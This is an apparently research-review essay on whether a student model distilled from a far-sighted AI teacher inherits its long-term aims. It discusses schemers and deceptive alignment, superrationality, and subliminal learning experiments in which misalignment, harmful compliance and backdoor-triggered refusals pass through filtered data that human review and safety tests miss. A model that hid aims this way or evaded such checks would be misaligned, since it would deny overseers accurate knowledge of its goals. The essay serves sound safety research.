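TekhneMakre described how an imitator might come to have aims of its own. A model can have myopic training and still need to produce actions that work out well in the distant future. In TekhneMakre's view, such a model will by default think about the distant future and then, again by default, come to pursue particular outcomes there, at which point it will almost certainly be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that a model trained to predict a far-sighted agent would tend to acquire long-term aims by default, but denied that it had to. They disagreed about how unnatural an exception would be, since TekhneMakre thought a system that reasons strategically in order to imitate is already very close to one that reasons strategically for itself.

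### Which student is the simpler program

One way to make "natural" more precise is to ask which kind of student has the shorter description. If training picks at random among the programs that fit the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's chance, then a program 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely to be picked.

An imitator of a far-sighted agent contains a model of far-sighted choice, so the comparison first needs a rule for which programs count as short-sighted. A program's evaluators are the parts that choose among options. The program counts as short-sighted if every evaluator whose choice could become its output is short-sighted, even if its other evaluators are not.

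Suppose the student drafts three emails and sends the one the teacher would most likely have sent. To predict the teacher's choice, it may simulate the teacher weighing each supplier's effect on Acme's future. This simulated reasoning is far-sighted, but the student uses it only to judge which draft is most like the teacher's email, so it counts as a myopic imitator. It would not count as one if it sent whichever draft would help Acme most.

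This rule relies on keeping the drafts fully separate from the information about them. A student could skip the last comparison and send whatever the simulated teacher picked. The output would then be a far-sighted evaluator's choice, and it is unclear in what sense the student would still be short-sighted.

This measure of length assumes that the network learned many reusable functions and concepts in pretraining and that the ones it uses most have the shortest internal names. In an efficient code, a concept that accounts for a fraction $p$ of all references needs a name of about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is about 10 bits for one reference in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. A model pretrained on human writing must already have some function for predicting what people say, so to imitate a person it only has to call that function and specify the person and the situation. A competing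 deceptive model has to refer to a planning procedure, a goal, and probably its own situation.

If the imitator needed three 15-bit names and the rival four, the imitator would be about 33,000 times as likely. Under these assumptions, myopic imitators usually beat their rivals, although the two leading candidates both have weaknesses. One predicts the person's response, but sometimes loses to a rival because it cannot exploit flaws in how training measures success. The other predicts whatever the training set contains, including its flaws, and generalises terribly in some cases.

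The result depends on the very strong assumptions that the network works like a compact program, with an internal interpreter that runs it, and that simplicity alone determines which program emerges from training. Current networks seem to rely more on collections of small circuits and on interpolation between examples, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

A student distilled from a particular AI system may have no ready-made function for predicting that system. To build one, it would have to represent the teacher's planning and goal. A student that pursued the goal directly could use the same two parts without an instruction to predict the teacher. If the teacher rarely makes mistakes, simplicity might therefore favour sharing its goal.

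### What fills the gaps in an imperfect copy

Errors can also remove the imitator's advantage. In the description-length comparison, a program has to fit the training data perfectly, so an imitator with a slightly wrong model of its teacher must store a correction for each error. Two corrections of 10 bits each would turn the 15-bit lead in the example into a 5-bit deficit, making the deceptive rival 32 times as likely as the imitator.

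A simplicity bias would also favour any compact way to produce many corrections at once. A capable planner that imitates for its own reasons is good at this, because it can work out the right answer wherever the simpler imitator fails. The student might then contain both the safe imitator the developer wanted and the unsafe planner the developer hoped to avoid. In the worst case, training would have produced the same planner anyway, so the safe imitator would have made no difference.

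*Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, accepts that any imperfect imitation of a human would be unsafe. A commenter, Edouard Harris, restated Hubinger's argument as a plan to copy a trustworthy person called Bob and run the copy very fast. Yudkowsky likewise objected that the copies would be imperfect and would become lethal once developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob would not be safe to scale up this way, but said the post called for a model whose actual objective is to imitate.

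Distilled students are often smaller than their teachers, so their copying is likely to be imperfect. If the teacher's aims are bad, some of the errors could even be welcome. But the developer has no guarantee that the student will copy the teacher's skills without its aims.

### The argument that imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more optimistic about models that imitate people. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an advanced imitator to behave indistinguishably from a person, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to explain carefully how training would fail to do this.

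Most such explanations involve a part of the imitator that has a goal of its own. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor must decide what to pay attention to, and that the part making these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. He argued that it could best achieve this goal by taking over the world and using all available resources to predict. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to believe it can affect the world. Its past decisions have affected only the computation around it, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model of its situation that covers only this computation explains all the evidence, so a preference for simple explanations favors it over a model that adds an effect on the Earth.

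One possible objection is that a predictor of humans has to model the Earth anyway, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter respond that an accurate description of the Earth would cover only the decisions the part actually makes. To choose between options, the part also needs information about what would happen if it decided differently, which would have to be added to the description.

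They give a related answer to Yudkowsky's later claim that any model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and their effects, and returns a plan. It may work out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless something sends those emails. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that any part of the imitator would carry out such a plan.

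The reply is weaker when the teacher is an AI agent whose job is to send such emails. The student then imitates the teacher's plan by writing an email, which the developer's software may send. The student could therefore carry out a harmful plan just by copying the teacher accurately, without any hidden part of the student taking control.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, drawing on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. In this scenario, one part of an imitator works out what a human would do, and another part, a schemer, approves that answer throughout training while waiting for a chance to act differently. The schemer's only useful job during training is to keep approving, which they note is trivial. Gradient descent, the procedure that slightly adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples, should therefore gradually repurpose the schemer's parameters for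 something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The schemer could not prevent this by behaving well, because it has essentially one choice, whether or not to approve, and that gives it almost no control over adjustments to a large number of parameters.

Cohen and Hutter are less confident of this argument than of those that do not depend on how the network is built. They think a version of it still holds if the schemer and the imitator share parameters, though that case is more complicated. They compare this to a network that learned to identify both the subjects of images and the artists in audio files. If its developers stopped training it on audio, its ability to recognise artists would decline as the shared parameters adapted to images.

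Applied to distillation, this reasoning suggests that a student would lose a long-term aim, or never form one, if it never needed the aim to predict the teacher's answers. But training would keep the aim in use if it included tasks where the aim changes the teacher's answers. If the student needs the teacher's planning and goal to predict those answers, training does not push it to lose them.

The rest of Cohen and Hutter's case depends heavily on the imitated agents being human. This is clearest in their response to the researcher David Krueger, who had suggested that a model might learn to "accomplish X optimally" because this is simpler than accomplishing X as a human would. They reply that human behaviour is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour, especially if optimal behaviour includes taking over the world to ensure success. They also consider the worry that the two explanations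 might be so close together in a messy network that training selects the wrong one. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that would improve the fit.

This is also a good answer to TekhneMakre's worry, provided that the explanations predict different outputs on the training data. A strong AI teacher may be close to optimal on the short tasks a developer selects. A student that imitates the teacher and one that pursues the teacher's goal would then produce nearly the same outputs, so training would do little to turn one into the other.

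Human limitations are another safeguard, and an AI teacher may not have them. Some people worry that a language model could treat its own text as a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over. According to Cohen and Hutter, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work. A student that imitates a more capable AI may have a teacher that knows one. Cohen and Hutter consider artificial agents that plan over the long term a serious danger and want regulators to restrict them more than imitation learners. A student distilled from such an agent is trained by imitation, but their main reason for calling imitation safe does not apply to it.

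### When a short-sighted student acts for the future

Even a true myopic imitator might sometimes act for the sake of later steps. For example, it might follow superrationality, the idea that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons exactly as it does.

Suppose an imitator can write an overly simple plan today, which loses it 1 point of matching accuracy but gains tomorrow's imitator 3 points by making tomorrow's behaviour easier to imitate. A myopic imitator doesn't care about tomorrow's gain. However, it may reason that yesterday's copy faced the same choice and decided the same way, so that if it simplifies, yesterday's copy did too, and it gains 3 points today. If it thinks the chance that yesterday's copy reasoned alike is more than one in three, it will simplify. It then imitates badly now in a way that makes later imitation easier, which its myopia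 was supposed to prevent.

An agent's uncertainty about its place in time can have a similar effect, as in the version of the button game where a press harms only agents after the thousandth step. If a language model reasoned this way at all, it would often have grounds for such uncertainty. It often has little evidence about the date or how many times it has run before, and it can receive the same prompt in training, in testing and long after release.

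Hubinger thinks the right decision theory can solve these problems. An agent that considers only what its action causes will treat yesterday's choice as fixed, so it only loses a point by simplifying. Under a stricter proposal called LCDT, the agent assumes that its action cannot influence any other agent. Joe Collman, another participant in the thread, expected LCDT to remove the bad incentives but leave the agent too broken to do anything useful. An imitator of HCH has to simulate people, and if it regards the simulated people as agents, it will assume that nothing it changes elsewhere in the simulation can affect them.

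Training on short tasks may also fail to produce a short-sighted objective. *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, defines an episode as the span of time over which training pushes a model to care about results. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that span. Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, and that short episodes can be used for this too if they are designed to produce long-term optimisation.

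Distillation on single-step tasks keeps the episodes short. But if a student has to reproduce choices that its teacher made for their distant effects, the training may still encourage long-term optimisation, even if the developer never intended it. Carlsmith's argument gives much less reason to expect a beyond-episode goal from training on tasks where those effects don't change the right answer.

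## How traits pass through data that does not show them

A student model can acquire some of its teacher's traits even from lists of numbers the teacher generated. A developer who distils a teacher only on tasks where its long-term aims make no difference to the right answer might therefore still pass on those aims, even though the training data would contain no far-sighted choices. Most experiments on this effect involve traits much simpler than an aim, such as a favourite animal. Which traits can pass depends partly on how the transfer works, and researchers disagree about that.

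### The subliminal learning experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue short lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 answers and kept only those made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. This removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, depending on the animal or tree in the prompt. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. This student never saw the system prompt.

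The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The figure was 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, so training on numbers in general doesn't explain the result. The effect also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to have its preference. This is closer to the case of a teacher with long-term aims, which it would probably have acquired in training.

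Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Their teacher had been trained to write insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. Students trained on it became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. A teacher's preference for an animal also passed to students through computer code.

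To check whether the filters had missed a subtle hint, the researchers read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. The trait also usually did not pass when the teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had contained references to owls that models in general could recognize, those students should have been able to learn from them too.

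### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step, of size ε, to reduce its own training loss $L_T$, which might measure how badly it predicts text about loving owls. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss at $\theta_0$, the direction in which it rises fastest, the teacher's new weights are

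$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon g$$

The student then takes one small step, of size α, to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs $x$, which may have nothing to do with owls. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the output on $x$ responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $-\varepsilon J(x) g$, so if the student minimises half the squared difference, its weights change by

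$$\Delta\theta_S \approx -\alpha\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\, g$$

To first order, which means ignoring effects much smaller than the steps themselves, the teacher's loss, measured on the student, changes by

$$\Delta L_T \approx g^\top \Delta\theta_S = -\alpha\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x) g \rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so imitation cannot raise this loss, whatever the inputs are. Imitation lowers the loss unless the teacher's training step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged. Logit distillation gives a slightly different formula but the same conclusion.

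Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is $a$, and it outputs the number $0.6a + 0.8b$. The teacher's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, so a training step of size 0.1 moves the teacher to $a = 0.1$ and leaves $b$ at zero. Its output rises from 0 to 0.06.

The student is trained only on that number. One step of size 1 towards matching it takes the student to $a = 0.036$ and $b = 0.048$. The student now writes exactly 0.06 and has picked up 36% of the teacher's fondness for owls. The teacher's loss, measured on the student, has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.465. Imitation stops there because the numbers match, so the student never acquires the other 64%. The step also changed $b$, which the teacher's training did not change.

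A student with different internal connections could move the other way. If its number were $-0.6a + 0.8b$, the same step would take it to $a = -0.036$, weakening its preference for owls. In a real network these connections depend on the starting weights, which is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights.

The theorem guarantees very little about the size of the effect. If the number depended on $a$ with a coefficient of 0.1, and $b$'s coefficient rose so that one step still matched the teacher, the student would pick up only 1% of the preference. Critics objected that the theorem allows effects this small for all unrelated data, so nobody could have predicted the experimental results from it. One of the researchers agreed with that last point, but replied that the theorem still rules out something one might otherwise reasonably expect, which is that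 imitating a teacher on one kind of input could make a student less like the teacher on another.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher and student each take a single tiny training step, and that the student matches the teacher's full outputs on unfiltered data. The language-model experiments used many steps and trained the student on filtered samples of the teacher's text.

### Learning digits from noise

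A simpler experiment comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. Cloud and colleagues gave a small network extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then taught it to recognise handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones, and they trained the teacher only on the digit outputs. The extra outputs changed too, but only because all the outputs share the network's earlier layers.

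The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's digit outputs. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with individual students ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would get about 10%.

Kitkana and Arora then found that at 78% of the training steps, the direction that improved imitation also slightly improved digit recognition. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, about 89.6 degrees apart on average. But when they removed the small shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs about as well as before. A very weak pull towards the teacher can therefore have a large effect if it persists over many steps, which partly answers the objection about size. The experiment doesn't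 establish that the pull is equally persistent in a large language model.

### How a preference gets into the numbers

One possible explanation is that language models "entangle" unrelated tokens. Their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, but their internal activity has only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot represent every token independently. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that, as a result, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and vice versa. A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" a little more often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favour owls too.

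They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, the rate at which it chose cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals. The numbers entangled with an animal also usually appeared more often in lists from a teacher that loved that animal. But when the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token it gave a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens such as "087" seem to be only part of the explanation.

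Later evidence suggests that entanglement plays a fairly small role. Simon Schrodi and collaborators found that traits still passed after they excluded entangled tokens from the training data, as recounted in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement contributes to the transfer of preferences through numbers but is not the main cause. The term also has several possible meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four, including that two tokens become more likely together and that an internal state linked to one controls the other.

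Schrodi and collaborators instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different things. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers left these tokens out of training. This resembles the button game, where a choice is evidence about the teacher only if another teacher would have chosen differently. The result shows where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how a few unusual numbers produce a preference for owls.

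The unusual numbers might be related in meaning to the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that loves cats could write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental connections. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, which suggests that accidental connections play an important part. The paper compares the teacher to a random network that turns each trait into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. A student with the same weights has the same accidental connections, so training can recover the trait from the pattern. The evidence comes from two fairly small models,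 usually with eight animals each, and only one way of adding noise.

The patterns do not seem completely arbitrary, though, because teachers with similar preferences leave similar traces. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers different favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how training on their outputs changed the probability of every possible favourite. Similar traits tended to pass together. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. In one example, data from a teacher that loved vermilion multiplied the typical probability of "red" by about 50,000, from a very low starting point, but that of "vermilion" by only 1.2.

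This complicates testing a student for a particular inherited trait. A student of the purchasing model in the earlier example might come to favour large suppliers in general without specially preferring Acme, and a test only for favouritism towards Acme would miss the change.

### A single direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues give a fuller account of what the student learns. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. A vector for cats, for example, might make a model mention cats when answering all sorts of questions. Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one from the teacher's outputs.

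They measured the prompt's average effect on the original model's internal activity $h$ across many inputs $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The vector $v_{\text{student}}$ was obtained in the same way, by comparing the student's activity with the original model's when both had a neutral prompt. During training, the two vectors came to point in similar directions.

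Blank and colleagues then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait, even though the system prompt was still there. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the trait. Undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, and adding that vector to the original model produced the trait without any training. They found similar results with code and with a teacher that had acquired its trait through fine-tuning.

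This account fits well with the idea of accidental connections. Adding a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, for no meaningful reason. A filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps predict those numbers, and so it also acquires the fondness for cats.

How well a vector steers the original model toward a trait also helps predict whether that trait will pass to a student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how well a vector could make the original model prefer the animal with how often a trained student named it. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.75 in Qwen. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's preference, and none of those preferences passed to the student. Zhao and Zhong found a similar pattern.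 Across 12 settings, the effects of steering correlated with the pattern of transfer between traits at 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for measures of entanglement.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, used a steering vector as the teacher's trait so that they could measure exactly how much of it a student recovered. Some parts of the vector affect the numbers strongly and others barely at all. If λ measures the strength of a part's effect and η is the size of each training step, then after $k$ steps without sampling noise the student has recovered a fraction

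$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of that part. With ηλ = 0.1, this is 65% after ten steps. With ηλ = 0.001, it is only 1% after ten steps but 63% after a thousand. In the example with two weights, imitation stopped at 36% because a single kind of output gave the student no information about the rest. Number lists seem to be more revealing. When Chen and colleagues gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, it recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples. With sampled text, it did much worse even with tens of thousands, because further training also amplified the random noise in the samples.

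### Where the explanations conflict

Hadley and Gultepe agree with Blank and colleagues that a student learns a steering vector when researchers use one to create the teacher's trait. But Hadley and Gultepe found no such vector when the trait came from a system prompt, although the students acquired the trait just as well. This disagreement could come partly from how they defined the vector. They derived it from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the teacher's own prompt as the teacher prepared to write numbers. That difference doesn't explain why a steering vector that Hadley and Gultepe trained directly on numbers from prompted teachers failed to reproduce the trait. Both groups used the same Llama model for some experiments, but Blank and colleagues ran their main tests on two other models, so the results may still depend partly on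 the model.

A system prompt affects a model at every layer, so a single vector may not capture its full effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead treats the student's training as a way of recovering the teacher's system prompt. Two changes that made training more like learning a new prompt strengthened subliminal learning, even in Llama-3 models that otherwise showed little of it.

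The effect also depends heavily on how developers train the student. Many of these studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. The "rank" limits how complicated the additions can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full training in three language models. These results don't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be extremely small. The effect can also occur without LoRA, as it did in the digit experiment. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear which method produced the strong results with GPT-4.1 nano.

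A student that has acquired a trait may show it only in settings similar to those it was trained in. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time. With no system prompt, it did so 13% of the time, not much above the original model's 8.9%. A safety test without the training prompt would therefore have largely missed the trait.

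### How much of a trait passes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's unsafe behaviour passed to its students. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. König and colleagues subtracted different amounts of that direction to vary how often Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with such requests.

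Each steered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers to the same prompts from the unsteered teacher. The researchers then gave all the models 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged how often each gave an unsafe response. They defined the transfer ratio as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{steered teacher's rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's rate}}$$

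A ratio of 0 means that none of the change passed to the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Steering strength | Llama teacher unsafe | Qwen teacher unsafe | Llama student unsafe | Qwen student unsafe | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
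| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama students remained almost as safe as the control until their teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing. The Qwen students became less safe gradually, and the ratio rose with steering strength. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so the figure of 0.25 is more reliable than 0.32.

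These ratios are probably a poor guide to how much of a more complicated trait would pass. Refusal was already known to depend largely on one direction, which makes it a favourable case for transfer. The training data also consisted of ordinary answers, where differences in tone or caution can show more easily than in lists of numbers. König and colleagues did not test teachers steered in a random direction, so some of the safety loss may have occurred with any disturbed teacher.

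### Could a long-term aim pass this way?

A constant steering vector is a natural way to represent a bias, because a vector that makes a model favour Acme will tend to do so in every email. But a model that aims to make Acme the only supplier should sometimes do the opposite, as in the audit example. Averaging the teacher's internal activity over many emails would capture only what the emails have in common, which might be little more than frequent activity related to Acme.

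Some evidence suggests that a student picks up the topic of a teacher's trait more easily than the teacher's attitude towards that topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on a teacher's number lists changed how students represented and generated images, and the changes were largely the same whether the teacher loved or hated cats. If aims pass in the same way, a student of the purchasing model might become preoccupied with Acme without wanting it to succeed.

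But a single direction might be enough to pass on an aim that the student already knows how to pursue. A one-sentence system prompt could tell a capable model to make Acme the only supplier, and the model could work out for itself what to do about the audit. A vector that had the same effect as that sentence would pass on the aim, and the student would use its existing abilities to plan how to achieve it.

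Developers could test this without training a student. They could measure the average difference in internal activity between the teacher and its base model, add that difference to the base model's activity, and then give the steered model the audit case. If it recommended the rival in order to protect Acme's position, the aim could plausibly transfer subliminally. If it only praised Acme more often, Blank and colleagues' results would suggest that a student is more likely to pick up the bias than the aim. The test would not be conclusive, because their results concern much simpler traits, and steering sometimes failed to predict transfer even for those. For example, steering easily produced a preference for peacocks, but a Qwen student acquired it only after much longer training.

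An aim that relies on planning skills the teacher learned after it diverged from the student would be harder to pass on as a single direction. The digit experiment shows that passing on such an aim is still possible in principle. Students trained on noise learned much of the teacher's skill at recognising digits, which requires different answers for different images and so could not come from a constant shift. But the network was very small and the students had access to the teacher's exact extra outputs, both of which made the transfer easier.

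The theorem also applies to complex traits. The teacher's loss function could measure failure to achieve a goal over thousands of steps, and a small update toward imitating the teacher on single-step tasks still could not increase the student's loss on that function to first order. But a teacher that has gone through extensive long-horizon training may be too far from the shared starting weights for the theorem to be of much use. A student could also reduce the loss by becoming more skilled, without adopting the goal.

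The transfer of misalignment is less informative about long-term aims than it may seem, because giving harmful answers across many topics can also be a fairly constant tendency. Other research has linked such broad misalignment to single directions inside models. The closest attempt to transmit a long-term aim was probably one involving wealth-seeking behaviour, which one of the original researchers said had failed. Without details, it is unclear whether the trait was too complicated to pass on or the teacher and dataset were unsuitable.

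## Which traits pass: constant biases, triggered behaviour and different training signals

A trait can fail to pass to a student because it doesn't affect the outputs the student learns from. A constant bias, such as a preference for owls, shifts the teacher's outputs almost everywhere, so it can slightly alter every number list the teacher writes. A conditional behaviour leaves the outputs unchanged until its condition occurs. For example, a teacher that behaves normally until it sees a particular word may write ordinary lists. When the condition is a particular trigger, researchers call the behaviour a backdoor.

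### How much evidence the training data contain

Imagine two teachers that are identical except that one has the trait. For a prompt $x$, the difference between their responses is

$$D(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trait}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{control}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is also the average strength of the evidence for the trait in one response, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If a fraction $f$ of the training prompts contain the trait's condition, the average evidence per response is

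$$f\,D_{\text{present}} + (1-f)\,D_{\text{absent}}$$

A constant bias has about the same $D$ on every prompt, so the developer's choice of prompts hardly matters. A perfectly contained conditional behaviour has a $D_{\text{absent}}$ of zero. If its $D_{\text{present}}$ is 3, each response that shows the behaviour favours the trait by about 20 to 1. If the condition appears in 2% of prompts, the average $D$ is 0.06 per response, the same as for a constant bias with a $D$ of 0.06 on every prompt. If the condition never appears, the average is zero, even when the student trains on the teacher's exact probabilities.

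Real networks probably don't confine a behaviour to its trigger this perfectly, and when they don't, the training signal matters. Suppose the original model refuses one ordinary request in a million, while a teacher with a hidden tendency to refuse does so once in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 of the teacher's responses has a 74% chance of containing no refusals, so a student trained on that text would probably never see one. If the student were trained on the teacher's output probabilities instead, every response would push it very slightly towards refusing.

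On the teacher's text, the losses for sequence distillation and logit distillation push the student in the same direction on average, but sampled text adds a lot of noise. A student trained on text should therefore be able to pick up the same faint signal if it gets enough text.

### Benchmark knowledge and a hidden refusal

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad trait with a conditional one under the same training methods. For the broad trait, they fine-tuned teachers on one of two multiple-choice science tests, the graduate-level GPQA or the easier ARC-Challenge. For the conditional trait, they trained teachers to answer normally but refuse any request that contained a trigger. Half of these teachers' training examples were normal requests with normal answers.

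The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one. The researchers trained the students on lists of numbers or on answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities as the training signal. None of the material contained test questions. The table gives averages over the four students. Its last row shows the trigger that transferred most, out of four.

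| | Before distillation | Number lists, text | Number lists, probabilities | Ordinary answers, text | Ordinary answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals with trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels on average. The triggered refusals hardly passed through text, although the teachers refused at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. When trained on probabilities for ordinary questions, the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of triggered requests, and the smallest Qwen student refused 19%. Averaged over all four triggers, students refused 1.7% of triggered requests after training on text and 20.5% after training on probabilities. The original models refused 2.2%.

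Some of the benchmark gains might have come from the extra training. To check this, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen student with a clean teacher that had not trained on either test. On ARC-Challenge, number lists from the clean teacher lowered the student's accuracy by 2.6 points, while lists from the benchmark teacher raised it by 6.3. With text answers to ordinary questions, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with the clean teacher and rose by 7.3 with the benchmark teacher.

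The GPQA evidence is much weaker. Number lists from the clean teacher raised the student's score by 2.0 points, and lists from the benchmark teacher raised it by 3.5. The version of the test used has only 198 questions, so the difference is three questions. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The ARC gains appeared only in the Qwen students. The Gemma students' accuracy changed by less than one point in every channel. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B, at 89.4%, was already too accurate to improve much. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had little to pass on, because it scored 88.6% after its benchmark training, slightly lower than before.

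It is also unclear how much of what the students picked up was knowledge. The teachers learned to answer with a single letter, and the students took the tests in the same format. A student could have got better at answering in that format without learning any science.

The researchers attribute the contrast to the traits' structure. Benchmark training seems to change a teacher's outputs broadly, while a backdoor leaves few traces when its trigger is absent. The training method may have added to the contrast. The researchers updated all of the students' weights and used only 3,000 examples, and earlier studies found that even a preference for a particular animal did not pass to students when all their weights were trained.

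The behaviour the students inherited was more flexible than a memorised reply. Every teacher refused with the same fixed sentence, but no student repeated it. Some students apologised in their own words, and others claimed that the trigger was a typing error that made the request impossible. Searching for the teachers' sentence would have detected no transfer, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

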